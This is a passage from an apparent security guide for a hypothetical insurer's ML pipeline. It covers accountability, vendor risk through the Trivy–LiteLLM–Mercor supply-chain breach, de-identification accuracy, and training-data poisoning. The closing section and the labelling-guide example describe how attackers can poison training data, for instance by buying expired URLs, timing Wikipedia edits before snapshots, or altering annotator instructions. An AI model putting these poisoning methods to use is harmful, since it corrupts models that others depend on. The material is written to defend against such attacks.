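Companies differ widely on who is responsible for AI security. Proofpoint (2025), a security company, reported that 29% of respondents put it under the chief information officer, 17% under the chief data officer and 15% under infrastructure teams. Surprisingly, the chief information security officer came last of these four, at 14.5%. Proofpoint sells products to companies worried about such confusion, so its figures need some caution. Many organisations may also have no process for the responsible team to run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% had processes for evaluating the security of AI.

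Practitioners have long tended to expect someone else to secure their AI systems. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations. All considered the security of AI systems important to their business, but only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning. One respondent rented machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust. Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as PyTorch were already secure against manipulation. The interviews predate the wide use of language models by companies, so they are a poor guide to staffing today. But *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar habit. Developers leave security to the language model, through vague instructions, or to users who can't fully judge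 the risk.

The people who train models often don't regard security as their job. In 13 of the 15 interviews in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners named an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption, and in the other two they named none. Eight interviews also included a defence against attacks on the model, but the practitioners had often built it into the pipeline without thinking of it as security. For example, a scientist who removes odd-looking training examples to improve the scores may be protecting the insurer against poisoning without knowing it, and she might drop the step if the scores no longer need it.

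Practitioners' knowledge of security seems to affect how much they worry about attacks on machine learning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived threats. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with education in security (p = 0.017) and work experience in security (p = 0.035), but not significantly with education in machine learning (p = 0.101) or work experience in machine learning (p = 0.056).

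This study is weak evidence. Ten of the 12 people had worked in machine learning, which leaves only two for comparison, and the p-value of 0.056 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It was also one of six such tests. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance of at least one result below 0.05. The larger survey makes the general idea more believable, but neither study covered which team should be accountable.

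Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners for a 2023 study whose title quotes one of them as saying "security is not my field, i'm a stats guy". In 2022, Nahar and colleagues examined how teams that build software around models collaborate, and grouped the difficulties under communication, documentation, engineering and process. AI coding tools may blur ownership further. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI to write code, found that some showed "diffused responsibility", meaning they were uncertain who answers for code that a machine wrote. Other developers in the study accepted personal responsibility or relied on their team's procedures.

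The insurer therefore shouldn't wait for an owner to volunteer. If it does, the work will probably go to whoever happens to have a security background, or to nobody.

### Seven decisions at the insurer

The person accountable for a step in the pipeline should be able to stop it and should bear the consequences if it goes wrong. That person often lacks some of the knowledge needed to make a decision, so someone who has it must agree before the decision takes effect. Agreeing doesn't make the second person accountable. For example, a claims handler who approves a sample of 200 summaries out of 20,000 can't be accountable for the ones she didn't read.

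The table lists the heads of teams because it is hard to hold a whole team accountable. It also includes a central security team of five people, which protects all the insurer's computers.

| Decision | Accountable | Who does the work | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a vendor | Head of data | Purchasing and security teams | Head of security |
| Accept a dataset for training | Head of data | Data engineers | A claims handler |
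| Grant research access | Head of science | Platform team | Head of data, if the data identifies customers |
| Approve a dependency | Head of platform | Platform team | Nobody |
| Release a model or change its use | Head of claims | Implementation team | Heads of science, implementation and security |
| Reuse logs for training | Head of data | Data and implementation engineers | Privacy officer |
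| Lead an incident | Head of security | Whichever teams run the affected parts | Nobody |

**Vendor approval.** Purchasing staff know the price and the contract but may not know that the letters contain health details. The head of data knows this and can refuse to send the file. ETSI requires due diligence on outside providers but doesn't specify who inside the firm should do it. Here the security team does it, though its checks will leave gaps. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), a study with 15 industry participants, reports a complaint that firms can't assure their clients of security because nobody can assure the firms that their vendors are secure. The head of data has to decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable and what the contract should require in return.

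**Dataset acceptance.** The scientists have a good claim to this decision because bad data ruins their model. But they also want the data quickly, and their test scores couldn't reveal the "liability accepted" mistake. The head of data is under less pressure to hurry, and the claims handler's sample would have exposed the mistake before training began.

**Research access.** The head of science approves access to letters for experiments, because only she can judge whether an experiment needs 500 letters or 50,000. If the head of data decided alone, he would have to take her word for it. But she is granting access to her own staff, so she has a strong incentive to be generous. The head of data must therefore also approve access to letters that identify customers, where excessive access does the most harm. The platform team issues the credentials and can make them expire by default.

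**Dependency approval.** The platform team should approve software packages, because a bad package on a shared computer endangers every team, and the platform team runs those computers and can block the download. It should also approve model files from public sites, because opening one can run a program. The head of science still chooses which model to use. A dataset that a scientist downloads from the same site needs the head of data's acceptance instead.

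**Model release.** The head of claims approves releases because she knows what "liability accepted" commits the insurer to and answers for wrong payments. The implementation engineers would usually make this decision because they understand the software, but they didn't know what the phrase committed the insurer to. In this table, changing what the software does with a summary counts as a release, so the engineer who sent letters with that phrase to the payment queue would have needed her approval, even though the model hadn't changed.

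Air Canada's experience supports putting the decision there. Its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. It lost the case in 2024 and had to pay the passenger $812.02. CoSAI interprets this as a case where nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That is an outsider's interpretation, not a finding of the case, but the insurer faces the same question of responsibility whenever its software acts on a summary.

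**Reuse of logs.** The implementation team holds the logs and knows which model version wrote each summary. But it isn't used to checking training data, so the head of data should put the logs through the same acceptance test as the vendor's work. The privacy officer must agree to the reuse because the logs contain full letters, which customers sent to settle a claim, not to train software.

The head of security should lead the response to every incident, because nobody knows at the start which team caused it. If the lead depended on the cause, the teams would have to agree on the cause before they could start the repair. The head of security has less at stake in that question than the teams that built the system and, unlike them, probably has staff on call at night. He should be able to switch off the summariser without asking anyone. If a shutdown lost each of the 900 staff 20 minutes a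 day, at £30 an hour, a mistaken one would cost £9,000 a day. A set of bad summaries would cost an estimated £150,000, more than 16 days of unnecessary shutdown.

The head of data is accountable for three of the seven decisions, which is a weakness because every check on incoming data suffers if he is overworked or under pressure from the scientists. Splitting the decisions would create more gaps between people's responsibilities, so it is probably better to give him a named deputy and direct access to an executive. Every decision needs a deputy anyway, to cover holidays. If the head of claims wants a release that the head of security opposes, one named executive should decide and record the reason.

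Naming someone in the table does little good unless that person has the staff and authority to act. If the head of data is accountable for accepting the 20,000 summaries but has no claims handler to read a sample and no right to delay training, he will approve the batch, and the table will only show who to blame if something goes wrong.

### Where to put the security knowledge

If the head of science is accountable for research access, she may need help with security. The insurer can have a central security team answer questions as they arise, place a security specialist among the scientists, or have the platform team build systems in which the easiest way to work is also safe. No study appears to compare the costs of these options.

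A **central security team** sees every handoff and treats the teams alike. It isn't bound by the science team's deadlines, so it can more easily refuse requests. Its drawbacks are delay and unfamiliarity with machine learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites research showing that practitioners don't always distinguish machine-learning security from general computer security, which can lead them to overestimate established measures. For instance, a security officer might approve the weights file because it contains no virus, without asking who wrote the training summaries.

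A **specialist in the science team** hears about experiments while the scientists are still planning them. She might notice that a notebook contains ten customers' letters before anyone emails it, or recognise that a routine cleaning step also protects against poisoning. But the insurer has to pay a full salary for someone who serves a team of only 12 and sees little of the vendor or the live software. She may also find it harder to object as the scientists become her friends, especially if the head of science decides her pay. The insurer can reduce this problem by having her report to the head of security.

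The platform team can make many decisions in advance by setting **safe defaults**. A training job could receive a credential that gives access only to accepted datasets and expires when the job ends. Package installers could fetch software only from a store of approved copies, and notebooks could delete their printed output when saved. Booth and colleagues write that automated tools should ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing model development. *AI Security Priorities* similarly proposes secure-by-default guidance for developers who aren't security experts. Both recommendations are based on expert opinion rather than measurements.

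Relying on defaults carries different risks from relying on people. If the platform team makes a mistake in the standard credential, it affects every training job. Scientists with unusual needs will look for a way around the system, and a private copy of the data on a laptop is worse than a slow approval. Defaults also can't be used to check whether the insurer has accepted liability, so the claims handler still has to read her sample.

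A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much working time the science team could lose waiting for security answers. Suppose the 12 scientists make 30 security requests a month and the central team takes three working days to answer each. If a scientist can do other useful work for two of those days, the science team loses one day per request, or 30 days a month. That is an eighth of its 240 working days a month.

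Suppose safe defaults would remove 24 of the 30 requests, and two engineers would need five months, or 200 working days in total, to build them. The defaults would save 24 days a month, so the time saved would match the time spent building them after a little over eight months, not counting maintenance. A specialist who answered the same 24 requests immediately would also save 24 days a month, but this would take about 20 days of her time every month for as long as she stayed.

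The result depends a lot on how much time the scientists lose. If each request takes only 0.3 of a day of their time, the defaults save about 7 days a month and take 28 months to make up for the work of building them, and the specialist spends nearly three times as much working time as she saves. The insurer could find out by recording its requests for a month before building the defaults or hiring a specialist. The calculation also leaves out the security benefits, which are the reason for having any of these arrangements. Preventing one serious leak would be worth many years of a specialist's salary, but nobody can say how likely she is to prevent one.

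A firm of this size would probably do best to build defaults for research access and dependencies, where requests are frequent and similar, and to have the central team check vendors and lead incidents. One scientist could spend a day a week as the link between the two groups. A laboratory with 300 scientists would have more reason to hire specialists, because it could share ten of them among its teams and its researchers would more often do work that the platform team had not anticipated.

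## Working with outside data providers

An organisation that hires a data provider risks exposing the confidential material it sends out and training on compromised material it gets back. The insurer's labelling vendor receives 20,000 letters and a guide to what a good summary contains. Suppose the insurer tells annotators in the guide to skip water damage under £500 because it pays those claims without an inspection. Anyone who reads the guide learns that a false claim for £490 will probably succeed. If the insurer later asks annotators to rate its model's summaries, it also has to give the vendor a credential for the model.

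An intruder who can read files on the vendor's computers may also be able to edit them, so a breach there can alter the summaries the insurer uses as training data, as well as cause a leak. Annotators can also cause harm unintentionally, for example by pasting letters into a public chatbot and submitting its summaries. The chatbot's operator then receives the letters, and the insurer trains its model on text written by a chatbot.

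A vendor's security also depends on its own suppliers, most of which its clients have never heard of. In March 2026, attackers got into a large data provider through a supplier.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

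The attack began with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security faults. On 19 March, attackers used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version. They also took over a companion tool that runs Trivy automatically when developers build software, and redirected 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces how the attackers used credentials from one victim to break into the next.

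One victim was LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. Its developers used Trivy to check their own code for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes. The team had not locked Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read a publishing credential it did not need. Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their current understanding, and the official advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), gives the same origin.

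On 24 March the attackers used the credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers get Python software. They bypassed LiteLLM's build system, so the malicious code did not appear in its source code. Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code when an application used the affected part of the library, while version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Both versions collected passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

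Mercor was using LiteLLM, and its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated 25 June, told affected experts that the malware had let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder had downloaded data. PyPI had blocked the malicious versions on the first day, so the later access probably came from stolen credentials that still worked or from a program the malware had left behind, though Mercor hasn't published those details. Either way, uninstalling LiteLLM would not have been enough to keep the intruder out. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tells affected users to replace every credential on the machine.

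Mercor publicly confirmed the incident on 1 April and called itself one of thousands of companies affected, according to Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. Meta then paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED reporting cited in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Benzinga reported that OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated and said the breach did not affect its users' data. Anthropic also investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

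Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor altogether, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. However, Mercor (2026) wrote in a June update that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

In April, contractors began suing Mercor over a data breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven class actions by 23 April. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

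### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM's own report puts the exposure at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives the quarantine time as 13:38, almost three hours after 10:39.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is the best available, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the download records. The 40-minute figure doesn't fit the other evidence. PyPI received its first complaint 79 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine at 40 minutes would have come before anybody complained. PyPI also counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. That would be about 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, when programmers normally install all versions of LiteLLM together about 1,700 times a minute. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, it is a plausible 780 a minute.

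LiteLLM's team uses a longer, more cautious window when advising users what to check. It says anyone who installed or upgraded the library up to 16:00 UTC may be affected, and by then the team and PyPI had deleted the packages. A company deciding which machines to examine should use that window, because it loses little by checking a few extra.

Many users avoided the malware because they had fixed, or "pinned", their version. A programmer can ask the installer for "LiteLLM", which fetches the newest release, or for "LiteLLM 1.82.6", which always fetches that release. On 24 March, only the first request fetched malware. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package was unaffected because its developers had pinned its components. PyPI compared the downloads with the normal rate and estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. There may have been fewer than 119,000 victims, since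 one build machine can download the same file many times.

Pinning would not have protected anyone who chose version 1.82.7 that morning, and a program that pinned its own dependencies could still fetch LiteLLM through another library that had not pinned it. A version label can also be redirected to different code, as happened with Trivy. PyPI therefore recommends recording a fingerprint of each file along with its version number. The insurer needs the same dependency controls for its own software, but it can only ask the vendor to adopt them.

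### What the intruder took

Mercor has confirmed that an intruder downloaded personal information. In its June update, the company said the breach affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, had a very limited effect on customers' information, and affected no employee data. These are Mercor's own conclusions. Outside specialists assisted the investigation, but the company has published only a summary.

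The figure of 4 terabytes comes from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have Mercor's source code and database records. Nolan described the claim as unconfirmed and reported that Mercor did not answer specific questions about it. Lapsus$ published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest the gang had some real data but don't show how much. Smalley reported a smaller claim of "hundreds of gigabytes".

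*Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a complaint that breaks the data down in more detail: 211 gigabytes of candidate records, about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, for a total of about 4.15 terabytes. But the complaint cites public reporting for these figures, so they probably come from the gang's claim rather than a second measurement.

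The number of people affected is also uncertain. The plaintiffs in one complaint estimate that the breach affected more than 40,000, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be 0.8% of five million, so their estimate and Mercor's "very limited subset" could both be right. It is harder to tell whether the AI companies lost anything valuable. The Next Web raised the possibility that the breach exposed their training methods, but none of the companies appears to have confirmed it.

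### Ranking vendors by what they hold

The insurer can't examine every supplier closely, and the size of the bill is a poor guide to which ones matter. The table lists four invented suppliers in the order the insurer should check them.

| Supplier | Yearly bill | What it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling vendor | £100,000 | 20,000 letters, many with health details, and the labelling guide | The summaries that the model learns from |
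| Translation firm | £15,000 | 600 letters with names and addresses | The text of those letters |
| Outside evaluators | £60,000 | Access to the model and 200 sample letters | The findings that managers read before a release |
| Staff training company | £250,000 | Names and work emails of 900 staff | Nothing in the pipeline |

A purchasing department that ranked suppliers by cost would put the training company first and the translators last, even though the translators hold 600 complete letters. It might leave out free software because there is no bill for it.

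The insurer should re-rank its suppliers whenever their access changes. If the labelling vendor receives a credential for the model, for example, the insurer has to consider what an intruder could do with it. It should question suppliers near the top of the ranking directly about their systems, since a security certificate may itself be in dispute. For example, it could ask how long a vendor would take to replace every credential on a machine that had installed malicious software. Mercor's intruder had access over a period of seven days, so a vendor that needs two weeks would be a worry.

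### Sending less data

Letters are safest if they never leave the insurer. The insurer's data engineers should first remove personal details from the letters they share, and they can also reduce how many letters the vendor holds at any time.

Suppose writing and checking a summary takes 15 minutes. The 20,000 letters then need 5,000 hours, or about 42 hours from each of the 120 annotators. The vendor could finish in just over a week if it received everything at once. If the insurer sent ten batches of 2,000, two a week, the work would take five weeks. But the vendor would never hold more than 4,000 letters if it deleted the first batch before the third arrived, the second before the fourth, and so on.

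The insurer estimated a 4% chance per year of a vendor leak causing a £9 million loss. If the loss were proportional to the number of letters, a leak of 4,000 would cost £1.8 million, and the expected yearly loss would fall from £360,000 to £72,000. The true saving would be smaller, because lawyers and investigators cost money even after a small leak. An intruder who stayed for a week would also see two more batches arrive, bringing the total to 8,000 letters.

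Batches also let the scientists train a trial model after each one. If the scores stop improving at 12,000 letters, the insurer can cancel the rest, so 8,000 customers' letters never go to the vendor.

### Separating clients and projects

Scale AI, another large labelling company, exposed its clients' material in 2025 without a break-in. Business Insider reported that June that it had been able to read thousands of pages in 85 of the company's Google Docs, which anyone with the link could open. They covered work for clients including Google, Meta and xAI. Some were marked "confidential", some listed contractors' private email addresses, and outsiders could edit some of them. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it managed.

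Labelling companies use public links because they have to get instructions to thousands of freelancers, many of whom have no company account. The editable documents were arguably the worse problem. Someone who added "record liability as accepted if the customer says so" to the insurer's guide could poison the training data without editing any summaries, because honest annotators would follow the altered instructions.

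Turning off public sharing for everyone is better than relying on each project manager to remember to do it. The insurer's contract can also require the vendor to keep the insurer's letters and guide in a separate space that only people on that project can open. This matters most if the vendor also works for a rival insurer. The head of data can check whether the guide is public by opening its link from a home computer without logging in.

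### Devices and accounts

The insurer could go further and keep the letters on its own system, where annotators read them through a browser and type their summaries. Mercor said a similar arrangement was why its customers lost so little, since many of them "operate on their own platforms rather than ours". The explanation is plausible because an intruder can't copy files from a provider's computers if they were never stored there, although Mercor had an interest in playing down the damage.

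Each annotator would have a named account that shows only her share of the current batch. With 2,000 letters split among 120 people, a thief with her password would get about 17 letters, or 34 if she also checks a colleague's. At present, a thief who got into the vendor's shared folder could take all 20,000. The vendor's managers need wider access to assign the work, so their accounts need a second proof of identity and closer monitoring.

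This takes up the platform team's time, and it gives 120 outsiders a login to an insurer's computer. The labelling system's only connection to the letter store should therefore be a program that delivers each batch. If the insurer can't build such a system, it should at least require the vendor to use company-managed computers and to replace shared or permanent credentials with ones that expire. Expiry helps only if it is quick, because a key that lasts an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year, like the publishing credentials that LiteLLM left in its build system.

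### Naming subcontractors

If the vendor hires 30 of its 120 annotators through an agency, the insurer's contract should require the vendor to name the agency, get approval before using it and hold it to the same terms. The insurer could also ask the vendor to use only its own 90 employees. Each would then work about 56 hours instead of 42. This adds roughly two days, which seems a small delay for removing a whole company from the supply chain.

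Cutting the number of annotators further, to 30, would leave fewer people who could leak a letter, but each would write 667 summaries, or 3.3% of the training set, instead of 167. One dishonest annotator could then do four times as much damage, so the insurer probably shouldn't go far below 90.

A list of the vendor's subcontractors would not have included LiteLLM, because LiteLLM is software, not a company the vendor hired. A list of every program the vendor uses becomes useful the day after an attack, when the insurer wants to know within an hour whether the vendor uses the affected program. It would have been little help beforehand, because nothing about Trivy would have looked suspicious on 18 March.

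### Deadlines for notice and deletion

Mercor first emailed its experts about the incident in early April. The notice explaining which of their details the intruder had downloaded is dated 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. Mercor wrote that it needed the time to be accurate, which is reasonable for a list of names but far too late for a client that has to protect its own systems. (Mercor says it was in regular contact with customers throughout.)

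The insurer's contract should require the vendor to send a warning within 24 hours of suspecting a breach, even if the vendor can only say which of the insurer's files it holds. A separate, full account can follow after 30 days. UK law usually gives a company like the insurer 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. If the vendor could wait until it had finished investigating, the insurer might learn of the breach months after its customers' details had gone on sale.

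Deletion also needs a date, and the end of the contract is a poor choice because the vendor may close before then. Sama, a labelling firm that had worked for Meta and OpenAI, was winding down and selling its assets by November 2026, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). When a company closes, the people who know where the backups are may leave first, and whoever is left has little reason to spend money on deleting a former client's files.

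The insurer should therefore require the vendor to delete the letters, including any backups, after each batch, and require anyone who takes over the vendor's business to do the same. The insurer would still have to trust the vendor that every copy is gone. If the letters never leave the insurer's own labelling system, the insurer can delete them itself.

### Cutting off access

Meta stopped working with Mercor, while OpenAI continued and investigated. Both choices are defensible, because continuing is less risky for a company that hosts the work on its own system. But a client has this choice only if it can close the vendor's accounts without the vendor's help. The insurer's platform team should practise this, for example by closing every vendor account on a quiet afternoon and asking an annotator to try opening a letter to confirm that access is blocked.

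Closing accounts prevents further loss but does not recover what was already taken. The insurer also has to consider whether the data it received during the intrusion was altered. Mercor reported that its intruder downloaded data and did not mention any changes to it. But if something similar happened at the labelling vendor, the data engineers should set aside every summary from that week until a claims handler has checked a new sample against the claim files.

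Stopping work abruptly takes wages from annotators who did nothing wrong. If they earn £12 an hour, and only when there is work, a two-week suspension that removes 2,000 hours of work costs them £24,000 in total. The risk of a suspension also gives the vendor a reason to keep quiet about a suspicion, because reporting it could mean losing its income. The insurer could agree to pay half the lost wages if the vendor reports within the 24 hours. This would cost £12,000, which is little compared with the cost of a late warning about a £9 million leak.

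### What monitoring costs the annotators

Monitoring annotators' work is an obvious way to stop them from copying letters, but it also creates records that can be stolen. According to PYMNTS, plaintiffs in the Mercor lawsuits allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the resulting data with clients, and that the breach exposed screenshots. If the plaintiffs are right, the monitoring created some of the stolen material. Mercor denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with all relevant laws. No court appears to have decided the matter.

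The same could easily happen at the insurer's vendor. A program that took a picture of each annotator's screen every ten minutes would take 30,000 pictures over 5,000 hours, and most would show part of a letter. The vendor would then have a second archive, with more pictures than there are letters, and a contract that mentioned only "letters" might not require anyone to delete it. If annotators use their own computers, some of the pictures would also show their bank accounts or messages from their families.

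Monitoring can catch people who share an account or paste letters into a chatbot, and it may deter dishonest annotators who know about it. But it would have done little against the attack on Mercor, where the intruder got in through malicious software.

The insurer can get most of the benefit of monitoring by recording only what happens inside the labelling system, including which account opened which letter and for how long. An annotator normally finishes about four letters an hour, so an account that opened all 34 of its letters in five minutes would stand out. The system can also block downloads and copying. These measures don't stop an annotator from photographing the screen with her phone. Filming her all day might, but it would be hard to justify when names and account numbers have already been removed and she can open only 34 letters.

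Annotators should know what the insurer records and who can see it, and the records need a deletion date. If the vendor checks faces or identity documents to prevent account sharing, it should keep the result of the check and delete the pictures, because an annotator whose pictures are stolen can't change her face the way she could change a password.

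## Cleaning and checking data before training

"Sanitisation" covers four jobs, including checking for tampering and removing names, and software that does one well can be useless for the others. For example, a program that removes bank account numbers cannot detect a false summary. The word "clean" can also be misunderstood. When the insurer's head of data says the letters are clean, the scientists may think nobody has tampered with them, while the privacy officer may think they contain no names.

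### Four jobs with one name

| What to remove | Example at the insurer | Where the main check belongs | Where to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | A bank account number in a letter | Before letters go to the vendor | Before training and before reusing logs |
| Credentials | The password for a customer's online account | At intake | Before reusing logs |
| Malicious or corrupted records | A half-scanned page, or a summary that an annotator falsified | At intake for letters, before training for summaries | Before reusing logs |
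| Content the model should not learn | "Liability accepted" when the insurer has accepted nothing | Before training | Before reusing logs |

Claims staff need the personal data in the archive to pay people, so the engineers have to remove it from a copy instead, before sending that copy to the vendor. They can remove credentials at intake, because nobody later in the pipeline needs a customer's password. The insurer also has to cancel any password it finds, because somebody may already have read it. The engineers should remove broken scans at intake too, so that the insurer doesn't pay the vendor to summarise incomplete pages. The content check comes last because it depends on the summaries the vendor returns.

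These jobs can conflict. A claims handler checking a summary against the claim file needs the policy number, which the engineers have removed. The engineers should instead replace each policy number with a random reference and keep the table that links the two inside the company.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and government agencies from the US, UK and New Zealand recommend sanitising data before every training or fine-tuning run and holding user feedback to the same security standards as training data. Like ETSI, they cover personal details separately, under anonymisation, so a team that followed only the sanitisation advice could send customers' names to the vendor.

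### How many identifiers get through

Suppose each letter contains six identifiers: the customer's name at the top and again in the signature, an address, a policy number in two places and a bank account number. The insurer's detector finds 99% of them. The chance that it finds all six in a letter is 0.99⁶, or 94.1%, so about 5.9% of letters keep at least one. That is about 23,400 of the 400,000 letters, including about 1,170 of the 20,000 that go to the vendor. The other 22,200 stay in a store that the insurer controls, so extra cleaning is most valuable for the letters sent to the vendor.

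A second pass that catches 90% of the remaining identifiers cuts the share missed from 1% to 0.1%. About 120 of the 20,000 letters would still contain an identifier.

This figure assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, so that if the second finds 90% of all identifiers, it also finds 90% of those the first missed. That is optimistic, because an identifier that is hard for one program to detect is often hard for the other. Both may miss an identifier in smudged handwriting, or a surname such as Field that is also an ordinary word. If the second detector found only 30% of those the first missed, about 825 letters would still contain an identifier.

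The calculation also assumes that misses within a letter are independent, so it probably overestimates how many letters are affected. If the misses all fell in the same badly scanned letters, only 200 letters would be affected, but each would keep all six identifiers. A thief could do more with those 200 than with 1,170 letters that contain one identifier each.

Studies of medical records support the worry about shared mistakes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the reference labels used to grade it had missed. A second detector helps most when it works differently from the first. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a language model and a smaller neural network together found more than either did alone. A list of place names added about 3 percentage points when used without the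 language model, but only two or three extra items when used with it. The insurer would therefore gain more by combining pattern matching with a language model than by buying a second set of patterns.

The 99% figure may also be optimistic. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, two established tools found 75.9% and 80.1% of identifiers in notes about children with cancer. At 75.9%, about 16,200 of the insurer's 20,000 letters would still contain at least one identifier. Typed claim letters may well be easier than medical notes, but the insurer can only find out by testing its detector on its own letters. Two people could mark every identifier in 500 letters and compare their marks with the software's. If the software finds 99% of identifiers, it should miss about 30 out of 3,000.

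They should count missed identifiers by type, because an average can hide the worst misses. Presidio, a widely used free detector from Microsoft, found only 7% of the most sensitive identifiers in *REDACT* (2026), a test of such tools, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. Another detector found every patient's name in a set of hospital notes but only 72.7% of professions, according to *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026). That test included only 31 professions, so the 72.7% is a rough figure. Missed professions matter because a phrase like "the only vet in the village" can identify someone without giving her name.

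### When cleaning removes too much

A detector can find 100% of identifiers by deleting every word, so the insurer also needs to know its precision, the share of deletions that were correct. One of the tools tested on the cancer notes had a precision of 69.4%. If the insurer's detector combined that precision with its 99% success at finding identifiers, it would correctly remove 118,800 of them from the 20,000 letters and wrongly remove about 52,400 harmless details, an average of between two and three per letter.

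The same tool can remove too much and too little. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined transcripts that a data provider had cleaned with Presidio. The software had left 159 names in place, yet more than 90% of the items it had removed as phone numbers or driving licence numbers were probably not personal data. In a maths lesson, a long number is more likely to be part of a sum. (The researchers had to infer the deleted text from its context.)

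Deleting dates from claim letters can also remove information that annotators need. Suppose a customer writes that her kitchen burned on 3 March and she told the insurer on 9 May. Without the dates, the annotator can't see that she reported the fire nine weeks after it happened. The software could instead move every date in the letter by the same number of days, which hides the real dates but keeps the gap. The agencies similarly recommend replacing sensitive details with realistic false ones.

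Medical details are harder to clean. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models used for this kind of cleaning, warns that mistakes can change clinically relevant facts. If the engineers deleted every medical detail, the annotators would write summaries that don't mention injuries, and the model would learn to leave injuries out, which is the same result the insurer feared from a bribed annotator.

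Before letters go to the vendor, the insurer should still lean towards removing too much, because it can't undo a leak. It also has 380,000 letters in reserve, so it can swap out any letter on which its two detectors disagree. However, most of the letters it swaps out will probably be handwritten, and a model trained on few handwritten letters will do worse on them. Someone could clean 500 of the handwritten letters manually, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each.

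### Credentials and personal data in public datasets

The model the insurer downloaded was already trained on other people's data, much of it probably from the public web. Two audits in 2025 indicate what such data contains.

*Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of 2.67 billion web pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers use for training. Counting only credentials that still worked, Leon's team found 11,908 of them on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times. Despite the title, the team did not examine DeepSeek's own training data, which DeepSeek may have filtered. The team's employer, Truffle Security, makes the scanning software and benefits from publicity about leaked credentials, but a count of working keys is hard to exaggerate.

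The team worked with the services that had issued the keys to cancel several thousand of them. Canceling them protected the owners far better than deleting the keys from one archive would have, because other copies of the pages exist.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found personal information in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. The researchers argue that fixing a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with the harms of each model trained on it. The insurer can't clean the data used to train the model it downloaded, so it should search the model's summaries for names and account numbers that don't appear in the customer's letter.

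### How many bad records it takes to change a model

An outsider can get bad records into web data cheaply. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, described two ways to do it and examined 10 large datasets. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users download from it. Others, such as copies of Wikipedia, come from snapshots taken at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, which preserves the edit even if a moderator soon reverses it. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on such a dataset.

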